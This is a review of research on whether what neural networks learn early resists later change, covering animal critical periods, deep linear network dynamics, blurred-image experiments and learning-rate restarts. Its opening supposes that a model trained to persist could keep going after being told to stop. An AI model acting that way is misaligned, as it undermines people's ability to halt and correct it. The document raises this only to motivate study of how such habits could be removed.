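# Does what a neural network learns first become hard to change? Critical periods, primacy bias and the persistence of early learning

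## What it means for early learning to last

Neural networks learn some things early in training and others late. Researchers ask whether enough later training can always undo a bad start or an early habit, or whether some effects of the start remain. The question matters for AI safety because developers train their models on a very wide range of tasks, and some habits help with nearly all of them, such as persistence and keeping options open so that a plan can still change. If training rewards a habit like that in task after task, a model may pick it up early. Its developers may later want to remove it, for example because a model that persists in everything also keeps going after someone has told it to stop. They would then need to know whether learning the habit early made it harder to remove.

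### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training usually begins from small random weights. The network turns an input into an output, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the desired one. Gradient descent calculates which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and all the weights then take a small step in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. The cycle repeats thousands or millions of times on further examples. The procedure doesn't track whether a weight's value was learned early or late. Apart from some short-lived data in the optimizer (the program that carries out the steps), early training can affect later training only through the weight values it leaves.

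The layers between a neural network's input and output encode each input as patterns of activity, called representations. A network that sorts photographs may encode edges and textures in its early layers and whole objects in later ones. Behavior and representations can change separately, since a small adjustment to the last layer can reverse an answer without changing the earlier layers.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, by far the longest, a model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across a huge body of general text. Midtraining is the last part of that stage and usually includes a larger share of selected material, such as mathematics and code. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers and applying reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earned a reward. Fine-tuning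 means any further training of an already trained network on narrower data. Developers do much of their work on a model's behavior in post-training, after pretraining has already formed habits and representations.

### Critical periods in animals

The idea that a bad start can do permanent harm came to machine learning from neuroscience. In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye shut in young kittens. Wiesel (1981), in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, recalled that kittens with one eye closed for their first three months were blind in that eye afterwards. The defect lay in the visual cortex, where most cells now responded only to the other eye. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that over 98% of recorded cells had stopped responding to the deprived eye. The same treatment did not harm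 adult cats. Hubel and Wiesel called the period of vulnerability, which lasts three to four months in cats, the critical period.

Two of the monkey experiments in Wiesel's lecture show that whether the effects of early deprivation seem permanent depends on what is measured and on the age at which reversal is tried. One monkey had an eye closed for nine days at three weeks of age, then lived for four years with both eyes open. At first it seemed blind in the eye that had been closed. It slowly regained some use of that eye, reaching an acuity of 20/80 to 20/100 against 20/40 in the other, but most of the cells recorded in its cortex still did not respond to it. In other monkeys, the experimenters opened the closed eye and closed the good one. Doing this at three or six weeks of age switched nearly all the recorded cells to the eye that had been deprived first, but doing it at one year had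 no effect.

Biologists mostly explain the closing of the window by falling plasticity, meaning that connections become harder to change. In *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025) describe one mechanism. Experience gradually removes NMDA receptors from the synapses that bring sensory signals into the cortex. These receptors are proteins that allow a connection between nerve cells to change its strength, so those synapses then stay fixed for life, while others nearby can still change. Gorzek and Trachtenberg dispute much of the rest of the textbook account, including the belief that the window opens only about a week after the eyes do, but they agree that it closes and treat the closure as the defining feature. Some of the damage can still be treated. *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens* reports that a short stay in total darkness can restore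 sight in a deprived eye.

This explanation does not carry over to artificial networks. A weight has no receptors to lose, and if the learning rate stays constant, it can take steps as large at the end of training as at the start. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) considered the obvious substitutes, such as a learning rate that falls over time or units that get stuck at zero, and found critical periods in networks that had neither. Saxe's *Précis of Deep linear neural networks* proposes that the critical period serves a purpose. Early plasticity may set the brain's connections to values that make all later learning faster, much as pretraining does for a deep network.

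### Why shared structure tends to come first

For early learning to entrench a habit that is useful in many tasks, the network must learn that habit early. The clearest reason to expect that it will comes from deep linear networks, which are simple enough to solve by hand. A deep linear network has several layers and no nonlinear units, so its layers multiply out to a single matrix. Depth therefore adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it does change the course of learning.

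Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the course of learning for a network with two layers of weights. They began with the table of correlations between inputs and desired outputs. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits this table into independent input-output patterns, called singular modes, and gives each a singular value s that measures its strength. Their 2018 paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, illustrates this with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and with properties such as moving, flying and having petals. One mode separates the animals from the plants, and weaker modes separate the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree. The animal-plant mode is the strongest because it accounts for more of the data than either finer distinction.

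In the simplest case, a mode passes through two weights, one in each layer. Their product, K, is the strength with which the network currently expresses the mode, and learning is complete when K equals s. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the remaining error, s − K, and to the size of the other weight. If the two weights start out equal, it follows that

dK/dt = 2K(s − K)/τ

where τ is a time constant, larger when the learning rate is smaller. Because K multiplies the whole expression, a mode that starts near zero hardly grows at all for a while, then rises quickly, then levels off as the error runs out. Integrating the equation gives the time a mode needs to climb from its starting value K0 to half its full strength:

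t = (τ/2s) ln((s − K0)/K0)

The logarithm varies slowly, so the time depends mostly on the s in front of it, and a mode twice as strong takes a little over half as long.

Now suppose that an input requires a response of strength 2 in only one task. Its singular value is 2. If 25 tasks, each with its own output, require that response to the same input, the singular value is the length of a vector with 25 entries of 2, which is 2 × √25, or 10. Starting from K0 = 0.01, the response that serves one task reaches half strength at about 1.32τ. The shared response does so at about 0.35τ, nearly four times sooner, although it is no stronger within any single task. The singular value grows with the square root of the number of tasks, so with a hundred tasks it would be ten times as large as with one.

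These formulas require uncorrelated, equally scaled inputs and starting weights that are small, balanced between the layers and lined up so that the modes do not interfere. Saxe and colleagues found that simulations starting from ordinary small random weights followed nearly the same curves. One nonlinear network did too, though they warned that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem. Depth is also essential, because in a network with a single layer of weights, all the modes finish at about the same time.

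*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studied networks that translate from any of several input domains to any of several output domains. Such a network can build a separate route for every pairing or send them all through common layers, and the common layers learn faster because every pairing contributes to their updates. Once training covered roughly 40% of the pairings, the networks reliably learned the shared solution and could also handle pairings they hadn't been trained on. Networks with large initial weights still learned every pairing they trained on, but they formed no shared representation and failed on the rest.

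Whether a network learns shared structure first also depends on the optimizer. Muon, a recent optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, rescales each update so that all its directions have equal size. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, showed that a simplified version learns all the modes of a linear network at the same speed, so the weak ones finish first. On a translation task like the one above, ordinary gradient descent found the common structure, while the simplified Muon memorized the pairings one by one. How strongly a large language model tends to learn shared structure first has to be tested by experiment.

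What a network learns first does not necessarily last. In the linear network, K ends at s from any small positive starting value, so the order of learning does not affect the final result. Further training can also correct early errors. The network of Saxe and colleagues for a time predicts that salmon can fly, because it has learned what animals have in common but has not yet separated birds from fish. More of the same training removes the error. Early learning lasts only if something beyond the growth law preserves it, and competition between pathways in a network is one candidate.

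### Four things that "lasting" can mean

Discussions of early learning often run together four separate effects, and a good part of the apparent conflict in the evidence comes from this.

Early training can leave a network with a worse final result, so that even after plenty of good data it scores below a network that had good data from the start, just as the monkey's once-closed eye still saw less well than the other. Early training can also reduce the network's ability to learn. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and they measure it by comparing the network's progress on new data with that of a fresh network or an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Either effect can occur without the other, since a network may have a permanent weakness on one task but learn the next one well, or master every task so far and then learn the next one badly.

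Behavior is retained if the network still does what early training taught it. Very often it does not, because of catastrophic forgetting, the rapid loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something else. The updates for the new task overwrite weights that the old one relied on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, noted that many researchers had thought such forgetting inevitable. They reduced it by slowing down learning on the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, first with handwritten digits and then with a series of Atari games. A network that forgets old tasks is not necessarily good at learning new ones. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes networks that lose both their earlier abilities and their ability to learn, as their representations collapse over many tasks into fewer and fewer dimensions.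 A behavior may also survive only because the later data never conflicted with it, so survival alone does not show that the behavior is hard to change.

Early learning can also leave traces that no longer show in behavior but speed up relearning. Psychologists call the time saved "savings". Under the growth law, even a small trace can matter. Suppose forgetting weakens the response of strength 2 to 0.1, a twentieth of its original strength. Relearning it to half strength then takes about 0.74τ, compared with 1.32τ if it had fallen to 0.01.

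Something similar happens in language models. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it only on new ones. Recall of one group of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered even though those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. During the collapse, the new training had shifted all the old representations in the same direction, which hid the facts but left the differences between them nearly intact. When the researchers subtracted this shift, the collapse disappeared. The later decline was real loss, which can't be distinguished from the earlier collapse by testing behavior at a single moment.

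### The comparison that shows entrenchment

Entrenchment is the lasting influence of early training. Experimenters can test for it by giving networks different early training and the same later training, then checking whether the networks still differ. Observing that a single network keeps a habit is not enough, because the later data might have taught that habit to any network. The comparison can detect any of the four effects, depending on what the experimenter measures at the end. The result applies only to the amount of later training in the experiment, since a difference that persists after ten passes through the data may be gone after a hundred.

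Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, relearns facts faster after its recall of them has faded. Some copies of the model learned a set of invented facts. Matched copies saw the same names and answers equally often, but never paired. All the copies then trained on an identical stream of about 3,000 other facts, and once recall had faded, Zhou taught the original facts again. In all three runs, the copies that had once known a fact relearned it faster, with about 18% fewer updates than entirely new facts required. Copies that had earlier learned a wrong answer to the same question showed no such advantage, so practice with the question does not explain the result.

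The effect is modest, and the forgetting was only partial. Before relearning began, the copies that had known a fact were still biased toward the right answer, though the advantage remained after accounting for this bias. Zhou also found that two copies with the same history but different random seeds differed by more than the margin set in advance for treating two histories as equivalent. This problem affects every comparison of this sort, so a difference between early histories means little until the experimenter knows how much runs differ by chance.

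### Four positions

Researchers who have made such comparisons, or come close to them, fall roughly into four camps. The first holds that early experience fixes part of the outcome, so a temporary deficit at the start, such as the blurred pictures that Kleinman and colleagues mention, does harm that good data cannot later repair. The second, whose best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, agrees that a bad start does harm but holds that the right intervention, such as resetting some of the weights, can undo it. The third cites catastrophic forgetting and argues that later training overwrites earlier learning, so the most recent data determine what a network does. The fourth holds that later training changes a network's behavior but leaves the foundations of that behavior in place. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) supports this view, having found that when networks learned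 a second task, their highest layers changed greatly and many of their lower layers hardly changed.

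## The case that early experience fixes the outcome: image classifiers trained on blurred pictures

The best-known evidence for the first position comes from an experiment modeled on childhood cataracts. A cataract clouds the lens, and if surgeons remove it too late, the child may never see well through that eye. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a neural network first on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blur went on too long, the network never became as accurate as one trained only on sharp pictures. The researchers concluded that critical periods can arise from learning itself, without the biochemistry of an aging brain.

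### Blurring the first pictures

They used a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition in which small filters scan the picture for local patterns such as edges. It was trained to sort photographs into ten classes, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of color pictures measuring 32 by 32 pixels. For the first part of training, the researchers shrank every picture to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which kept its size but destroyed the fine detail. They then switched to the original pictures and trained for another 160 epochs, or passes through all the training pictures. A comparison network trained on the sharp pictures from the start, also for 160 epochs, so both networks got the same amount of training on sharp pictures.

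If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate, with up to three times the error rate of the comparison network. The damage was visible in the first layer, where a normal network develops many filters that respond to fine detail. A network trained on blurred pictures for too long had only smooth filters, and later training on sharp pictures did not change them.

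In a second version, the researchers started with sharp pictures, blurred them for just 40 epochs and then went back to sharp ones. They varied when the blur began to measure how sensitive the network was at each stage of training. Blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still climbing quickly, and little or no harm once accuracy had leveled off. Earlier experiments, in which kittens had one eye closed for 10 to 12 days at different ages, had found a sensitivity curve of much the same shape.

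### What the controls rule out

Some early deficits did no lasting harm. Achille and colleagues first trained networks on upside-down pictures or with the class names swapped, and these networks soon reached normal accuracy once the deficit ended. An upside-down photograph still contains edges and textures, and a network can correct swapped names by changing only its last layer. The critical period therefore affected the basic features that the network extracts from a picture, rather than the answers it gives based on those features.

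To test whether training on blurred pictures does harm only by taking up time the network needed for good data, the researchers replaced every picture with random noise, which contains no information about the real pictures. If lost time were the problem, noise should have done the most damage, but it did less than blur. They argue that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blur, falsely, that photographs have no fine detail. They compare this with animals raised in darkness, whose critical period lasts longer and whose later impairment is milder. They chose noise over blank pictures because a network can predict a blank picture perfectly and soon becomes unable to train on anything else. With noise, it has to memorize which label goes with which pattern.

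Other controls varied the network and the training method. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network whose shortcut connections help the error signal reach the early layers, had an even sharper critical period, so a weak signal in those layers does not explain the damage. A network without convolutional filters, trained on handwritten digits, also had a critical period. Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps using recent gradients, gave similar results to ordinary gradient descent. The same blur did more harm, however, in networks with more layers.

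The critical period was shorter and sharper without weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero, and stronger decay made it longer and less distinct. Achille and colleagues suggest that weight decay slows learning and keeps the upper layers from compensating for the blur, so the lower layers are more likely to learn new features when training switches to sharp pictures.

### The Fisher information account

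To explain these results, Achille and colleagues turned to a quantity called Fisher information. It measures how much the network's predictions change when someone nudges its weights slightly. A weight with little Fisher information can change, or even disappear, with hardly any effect. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the same measure to decide which weights to protect from forgetting. For the network as a whole, Achille and colleagues added up the values of the individual weights, a sum known as the trace:

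tr(F) = E[ ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖² ]

In this formula, p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for picture x, and the gradient ∇ measures how the logarithm of that probability changes with each weight. E is an average over the training pictures, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions rather than the correct answers.

This sum rose steeply in the early epochs and then fell once accuracy began to level off, although accuracy still improved slightly. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as memorization and the fall as the removal of redundant connections. They think the network loses "information plasticity" during the fall, meaning that it can no longer redistribute the work among its layers. The sensitivity to blur that they had measured with the moving window rose and fell along with the Fisher information of an undamaged network. This match is weaker evidence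 than it looks, because the researchers fitted one curve to the other with three adjustable constants, and because both curves have a single early hump, which a simple measure of how fast the network was learning might also have.

In a normal network, the middle layers held the most Fisher information. After 100 epochs of blurred pictures, it was concentrated in the top layers, and it stayed there when training switched to sharp pictures. When the blur ended earlier, the top layers lost some of it and the middle layers gained some. Upside-down pictures, which did no lasting harm, did not change the distribution. Noise shifted it toward the lowest layers, which may be why networks recovered from noise more easily than from blur.

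This shows where a damaged network differs from a healthy one, but it does not show that the fall in Fisher information prevented recovery. The learning rate was also falling, so no layer could change quickly late in training, whatever its Fisher information. A direct test would keep the Fisher information high and check whether the network recovered.

Achille and colleagues also explain the damage by the shape of the loss surface. Fisher information approximates how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. It rises and then falls during training, which suggests that the network goes through narrow passes in the surface before it reaches a wide valley. In their account, a network that took the wrong pass cannot get back. They prefer this to the idea that the network gets stuck in a single bad solution, because that would make the damage all-or-nothing, whereas it grew smoothly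 with the time spent training on blurred images.

### Regularization matters most at the start

Regularization is any method that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, so that it does better on new data. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) treated a lack of regularization as another kind of deficit. They studied weight decay and data augmentation, which consisted of randomly cropping and mirroring the training pictures. Networks that had either one for only the first 100 of 200 epochs did as well as networks that had it throughout. Starting weight decay 50 epochs late raised the error from 5% to 7%, even though it then stayed on until the end. In another test, the researchers used weight decay for only 50 epochs. It added 1.92 percentage points of accuracy when that period began at the start of training, 1.39 when it began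 at epoch 25 and 0.24 when it began at epoch 50.

Turning weight decay on or off late in training moved the weights a good deal, but only to other solutions of about the same quality. Timing mattered much less for data augmentation, which helped about equally in most stages of training when applied for 50 epochs.

These networks also complicate the Fisher information account. Achille and colleagues had found more Fisher information in damaged networks, but Golatkar and colleagues found that networks with a higher peak early in training were more accurate at the end, with a correlation of 0.92. In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) added a penalty on the trace of the Fisher information matrix to the loss, and accuracy on new data improved. Their experiment is evidence that Fisher information, or the curvature it approximates, affects a network's final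 accuracy and doesn't merely correlate with it. But in their networks a large early value went with poor results, the opposite of what Golatkar and colleagues found. Golatkar and colleagues suspect that too much and too little can both do harm, in which case researchers could not tell from the amount alone whether a network can still recover.

If regularization stops mattering after a certain point, developers could save money by dropping the expensive kinds. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, devised a way to find that point during a single run. They treat all the weights as one long vector and track how far its direction has turned from where it started. It turns quickly at first, then more slowly. They place the end of the critical period where the curve of this change, fitted over five epochs on scaled axes, becomes less steep than 45 degrees. For a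 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, this happened at epoch 24. As a check, they trained 200 networks, each switching from three augmented copies of every picture to one at a different epoch. After epoch 24, the extra copies no longer improved accuracy enough to justify their cost.

The method shortened training by up to 60%, usually with little loss of accuracy, though one network lost 2.36 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Extra augmentation stopped being worthwhile at epoch 24, but blur may stop doing harm at a different time. The full benefit of the extra copies was only about one percentage point.

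### Learning to combine two sources

Hubel and Wiesel's kittens had one good eye, whereas a network that receives only blurred pictures has no sharp input. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) built a closer equivalent in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*. They fed the left half of each CIFAR-10 picture into one pathway of a network and the right half into another, and the two pathways merged in later layers. They first trained the network with only the right half blurred, then for 180 epochs with both halves sharp.

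To find out which half a unit in the last layer responded to, they held one half of the picture fixed, varied the other and measured the variance V of the unit's activity. They did this for both halves and calculated

(V_left − V_right) / (V_left + V_right)

The result is 1 for a unit that responds only to the left half, −1 for one that responds only to the right half and 0 for one that responds equally to both. Most units were near 0 after normal training but near 1 after a long enough blur, much as the cells in the kittens' cortex responded only to the eye that had stayed open. Accuracy reflected little of this change. It fell only mildly, because the left half alone was usually enough to recognize the object.

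The researchers found a similar effect without degrading either source. They paired the left half of one picture with the right half of another and trained the network to classify one of the two. Even after training switched back to matching halves, nearly every unit responded to only one side. On CIFAR-10, this again reduced accuracy only slightly. The drop was much larger when the network had to name the action in a video from two frames, since motion shows up only in the difference between frames. Twenty epochs of mismatched frames early in a run of 120 lowered final accuracy by up to 20%.

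Kleinman and colleagues attribute this to competition between the sources, in which the one that gets ahead early suppresses the other. They later found support for this idea in deep linear networks, where briefly blocking one pathway early in training determines which pathway learns. If competition is the cause, a task that forces the network to combine its sources should protect it. They therefore trained a video network to fill in missing patches in pairs of frames, a task in which each frame helps with the other, before teaching it to name actions. A period of mismatched frames then did little harm, whenever it occurred. But the filling-in stage lasted 800 epochs, so the longer training may account for some of the protection.

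### Turning the learning rate back up

In the original blur experiment, the two networks saw the same number of sharp pictures, but the one that started on blurred pictures learned from them in smaller steps. Achille and colleagues multiplied the learning rate, which sets the step size, by 0.97 after every epoch. Developers commonly lower the rate like this because large steps make fast progress at first and small ones later let the weights settle. After 100 epochs, the rate has fallen to 0.97^100, or about 4.8%, of its starting value. A network that switches to sharp pictures at epoch 100 therefore trains on them for 160 epochs at about 4.8% of the rate used at the same point in the training of a network that saw sharp pictures from the start. For a switch at epoch 40 the ratio is 30%, and at epoch 60 it is 16%. The damage thus became severe over the same range in which the learning rate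 had become much smaller.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested whether the learning rate was responsible for the effect. Pawlak first reproduced it using ResNet-18, with a learning rate that fell from 0.1 to about 0.0048 by epoch 100. Accuracies were about a percentage point lower than in the original, but the pattern was the same. When Pawlak repeated the experiment and reset the rate to 0.1 at the switch to sharp pictures, the accuracy gap almost disappeared. Restarting at lower rates closed less of the gap. A restart at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blur gave worse results than no restart, because the normal schedule would still have been well above that rate.

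The same treatment worked on a second problem, warm-starting, in which a network trains on part of its data before it gets the rest. Pawlak trained networks on 1,000 sharp pictures, 2% of the total, and then on the full set. This lowered final accuracy by more than the blur had, and restoring the learning rate eliminated the drop.

Achille and colleagues had already tested part of this objection by repeating the blur experiment at a constant learning rate of 0.001. They still found a critical period, although a longer one, so the damage does not require a falling rate. But their usual schedule starts at a rate fifty times higher and takes about 128 epochs to fall to 0.001, so we don't know whether the damage would last at a large constant rate. Networks can also train poorly at a constant 0.001. When Golatkar and colleagues tried it, their networks ended with almost twice the normal error,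 and the researchers called the result inconclusive. Kleinman and colleagues repeated their two-pathway experiment at an even smaller constant rate, 0.0005.

The two sets of results are compatible if early blur leaves the weights in a region that training can leave only by taking large steps. Pawlak proposes something close to this, and it fits the geometric picture of Achille and colleagues, except that the network can get out of the valley. If so, their claim that no amount of additional training repairs the damage holds only for training with small steps.

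A falling learning rate does not explain every early effect, though. Fukase and colleagues kept the rate constant for the first 100 epochs, yet extra augmentation had lost most of its benefit by epoch 24.

It is also unclear whether a restart repairs the network or mostly erases what it had learned. The restart begins at the full learning rate and continues for 160 epochs, which amounts to a complete training run, so Pawlak's result may mean only that a network damaged by blur is nearly as good a starting point as random weights. The difference matters mainly when a developer wants to correct one early fault and preserve everything else the network has learned.

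### What average accuracy can miss

Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, question whether early blur should count as harm. Newborn babies see poorly, which may help them learn overall shapes before details. Raj and colleagues reduced the blur in stages over the first 40 of 200 epochs and kept mixing in some blurred pictures afterwards. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the error on clean pictures rose from 5.24% to 6.92%, but the error on pictures with noise, snow and other corruptions fell from 25.03% to 18.78%. Raj and colleagues accept that the critical-period hypothesis holds for accuracy on clean pictures but call it incomplete.

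A comparison by Raj and colleagues suggests that most of the benefit came from seeing some blurred pictures, and that it mattered little whether they came first. In that comparison, blurring 20% of the pictures throughout training, with no blurred stage at the start, gave an error of 18.02% on corrupted pictures, against 17.58% for their full method. They also found that a network that switched abruptly to sharp pictures after 20 epochs, and never saw a blurred one again, had an error of 20.21% on clean pictures. This is puzzling, because Achille and colleagues had found that such a short period of blur does little damage. Raj and colleagues attribute the high error to catastrophic forgetting, but forgetting how to recognize blurred pictures should not by itself make a network bad at sharp ones.

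Damage can also be confined to part of a task. Pawlak degraded the early pictures of only some of the ten classes, then trained on sharp pictures of all of them. Overall accuracy stayed high, but when one class had been degraded, the network wrongly assigned many pictures of the other classes to it. When five had been degraded, the network often confused those five with the other five, but it did not confuse the always-sharp classes with one another. A developer who checked only average accuracy could easily overlook these errors. Pawlak adds that such deficits respond less to learning-rate restarts, but the evidence is thinner than for the main result. The published comparison is between networks with and without the deficit, and it does not show what a restart changes.

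## Why an early winner keeps its place in a deep linear network

The blur experiments cannot show why early damage lasts, because so much changes at once while an image classifier trains. In a deep linear network, researchers can follow every step with equations. Kleinman and colleagues used such networks to study two situations. In the first, two pathways jointly produce an output, and the researchers stop one of them from learning for a while. This shows how a temporary lead becomes permanent. In the second, a network learns to fill the gaps in one table of numbers and then in another, which shows when early training makes the network's answers worse.

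### Two pathways, one error

The two-pathway network comes from Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice's *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (2022). Pathways A and B receive the same input, each passes it through its own D layers, and the network adds the results. As before, the data split into independent singular modes, so it is enough to follow one mode of strength s. Call the strengths with which the two pathways express it K_A and K_B. Only their sum affects the output, so the loss for this mode is

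½ (s − K_A − K_B)²

Suppose the weights are balanced, meaning that all D layers of a pathway have the same weight w for the mode. Then K = w^D. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the remaining error and to the product of the other D − 1 weights in its pathway:

dw/dt = w^(D−1) (s − K_A − K_B)/τ

By the chain rule, K changes D·w^(D−1) times as fast as w. Multiplying the two expressions gives w^(2D−2), which is the same as K^(2−2/D), and so

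dK_A/dt = D K_A^(2−2/D) (s − K_A − K_B)/τ

dK_B/dt = D K_B^(2−2/D) (s − K_A − K_B)/τ

With a single two-layer pathway, this reduces to the earlier growth law, 2K(s − K)/τ. Both equations have the same error in the last bracket, so when A reduces the error, it also reduces it for B. Once K_A alone is close to s, K_B stops growing, however small it still is. B's weights are as free to change as before, but there is no error left to change them.

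Dividing one equation by the other makes the error cancel:

dK_A/dK_B = (K_A/K_B)^(2−2/D)

How the pathways divide the mode therefore depends only on the depth and on their strengths when both begin to learn. Integrating gives a quantity that stays constant for the rest of training. At depth 2, it is the ratio K_A/K_B. At greater depths, it is the difference K_A^(2/D−1) − K_B^(2/D−1), which Shi and colleagues also derived.

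### A mode of strength 10

Suppose s is 10 and both pathways start at 0.01. An experimenter blocks B, freezing its weights, until A reaches 1. Most of the mode is still unlearned, and both pathways can now learn it.

At depth 2, A stays a hundred times as strong as B. Their strengths must add up to 10, so A ends at 9.90 and B at 0.10. At depth 3, the difference between their values of K^(−1/3) stays constant instead. Initially this value is 1 for A and 4.64 for B, a difference of 3.64. When A nears 10, its value has fallen to 0.46, so B's must be 4.11, which gives B a strength of 0.014. B therefore grows tenfold at depth 2 but by less than 50% at depth 3.

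Depth has this effect because it changes how a pathway's growth depends on its strength. With two layers, both pathways grow by the same percentage at every moment. With three, the percentage rises with the cube root of K, so a pathway a hundred times as strong grows 4.6 times as fast in percentage terms, and even a small lead matters a great deal. The table gives the final strengths of A and B after the block just described and after a shorter one that ends when A is only twice as strong as B.

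| Layers in each pathway | After a block that leaves A at 1 and B at 0.01 | After a block that leaves A at 0.02 and B at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.90 and 0.10 | 6.67 and 3.33 |
| 3 | 9.99 and 0.014 | 9.66 and 0.34 |
| 4 | 9.99 and 0.012 | 9.91 and 0.09 |

Now suppose that both pathways have grown to 5 before the experimenter blocks B. The error is zero, so A does not change during the block, and neither pathway changes afterwards. Blocking both pathways at the start also does no lasting harm, because they remain equal and later share the mode evenly. This fits an old finding, cited by Kleinman and colleagues, that closing one of a kitten's eyes early in life does more damage than closing both.

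Late blocks are harmless partly because of how the researchers designed them. They froze B's weights but kept adding B's output to the total, so A only had to learn whatever B had not yet learned. Closing an eye, by contrast, also cuts off its signal. If the block silenced a fully trained B, the error would be 5 and A, given time, would grow to 10. When B's output returned, the total would be too large and both would shrink, with A ending at 6.67 and B at 3.33 at depth 2, and at about 6.5 and 3.5 at depth 3. A long late block of this kind would therefore also leave a lasting imbalance, though a much smaller one than an early block would.

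### The simulations

In a deep network, one pathway can win without an early block. Shi and colleagues followed a mode of strength 10 from 100 random starting points at depths from 2 to 13, and found that the deeper the network, the more often one pathway ended up with nearly the whole mode. The pathways in a network of realistic size start slightly unequal, whereas in an infinitely wide network they would start equal and share every mode. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) describes the process as a race in which a pathway explains all the data if it finishes learning before the other has begun. An early block therefore mainly determines which pathway wins, and it gives the same pathway the advantage in every mode.

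Kleinman and colleagues first repeated this exercise while blocking B for 15 epochs, either at the start or from epoch 100. The early block shifted the outcome toward A, more strongly in deeper networks, while the late block made no noticeable difference. When both pathways started from very small weights, an early block of five epochs was enough to shift the outcome, but a late block of 10,000 epochs was not.

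They then trained an actual network, with four layers in each pathway, on a task with eight modes. The learning rate was constant, and the pathways started almost identical, so that without a block they would share the modes equally. Blocking B for the first 150 epochs left every mode in A. When the same block began at epoch 400, the network had already learned the four strongest modes, and these remained evenly shared, but the four weaker ones went to A. From epoch 750 on, a block had almost no effect. Each mode thus stops being vulnerable at a different time, starting with the strongest modes, which are learned earliest. Networks with two common kinds of nonlinear unit behaved similarly, except that with one kind, the block at epoch 400 also slightly disturbed partly learned modes.

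In a further experiment, the researchers blocked B for the first 200 epochs and permanently deleted the second mode from A. After the block, B learned only that mode, because A could not reduce the error there and left all of it for B to correct. The design copies a 1972 study in which Rainer Guillery closed one eye of young animals and damaged a small part of the retina in the other. The closed eye later developed normal connections only for the region damaged in the other eye.

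B's recovery confirms that the block had not reduced its ability to learn. In the model, the loser should be able to take over if the winner's output disappears at any point in training, but in Wiesel's monkeys, closing the good eye at one year of age no longer helped the deprived one. Competition may explain why the deprived eye loses, but something else, such as the biochemical changes that biologists describe, must explain why the loss later becomes irreversible.

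### When the data leave the answer open

The block leaves the two-pathway network just as accurate, because K_A and K_B always end up adding to s, and the network gives the same answers however s is split between the pathways. To study harm, Kleinman and colleagues turned to matrix completion, in which a network sees some entries of a table and predicts the others. A streaming service faces this problem when it estimates how viewers would rate films they have not seen.

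The missing entries can be predicted only if the table has a simple structure. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build it, which equals the number of singular values above zero. A table with 100 rows and 100 columns has 10,000 entries, but if its rank is 5, only 975 numbers can vary freely. In a deep linear network, the table is the product of D weight matrices, and training adjusts them until the product matches the known entries. Many different tables would match. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) explains that gradient descent with small steps from weights near zero tends to find one of low rank. Such a table usually gives good predictions if the true table also has low rank. The growth law accounts for this tendency because strong patterns grow first, and training ends when the known entries fit, before the weak patterns have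 grown much.

Earlier training can take this starting point away. Kleinman and colleagues trained a network first on a table of rank 10, then for 30,000 epochs on a table of rank 5, with 2,000 known entries in each. A three-layer network that switched within the first 10,000 epochs, before it had learned many of the first table's patterns, still found a low-rank solution and predicted well. When the switch came later, the network kept surplus patterns and predicted worse. Networks with smaller initial weights could train on the first table for longer without harm, but a very long first stage hurt them more than it hurt networks with larger initial weights.

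Starting with a table of rank 2 or 5 did no harm, since the network had no surplus patterns to carry over. The harm also disappeared when the researchers revealed 3,000 or 4,000 entries of each table. With 4,000, the network ended with exactly five patterns regardless of its earlier training. A rough count makes this plausible. A table of rank 10 has 1,900 free numbers, nearly enough to fit any 2,000 entries, so a network that already has ten patterns can match the new entries by adjusting all ten. With 4,000 entries it can't, and has to find the right five. Early training affected the predictions only when the later data were compatible with more than one answer.

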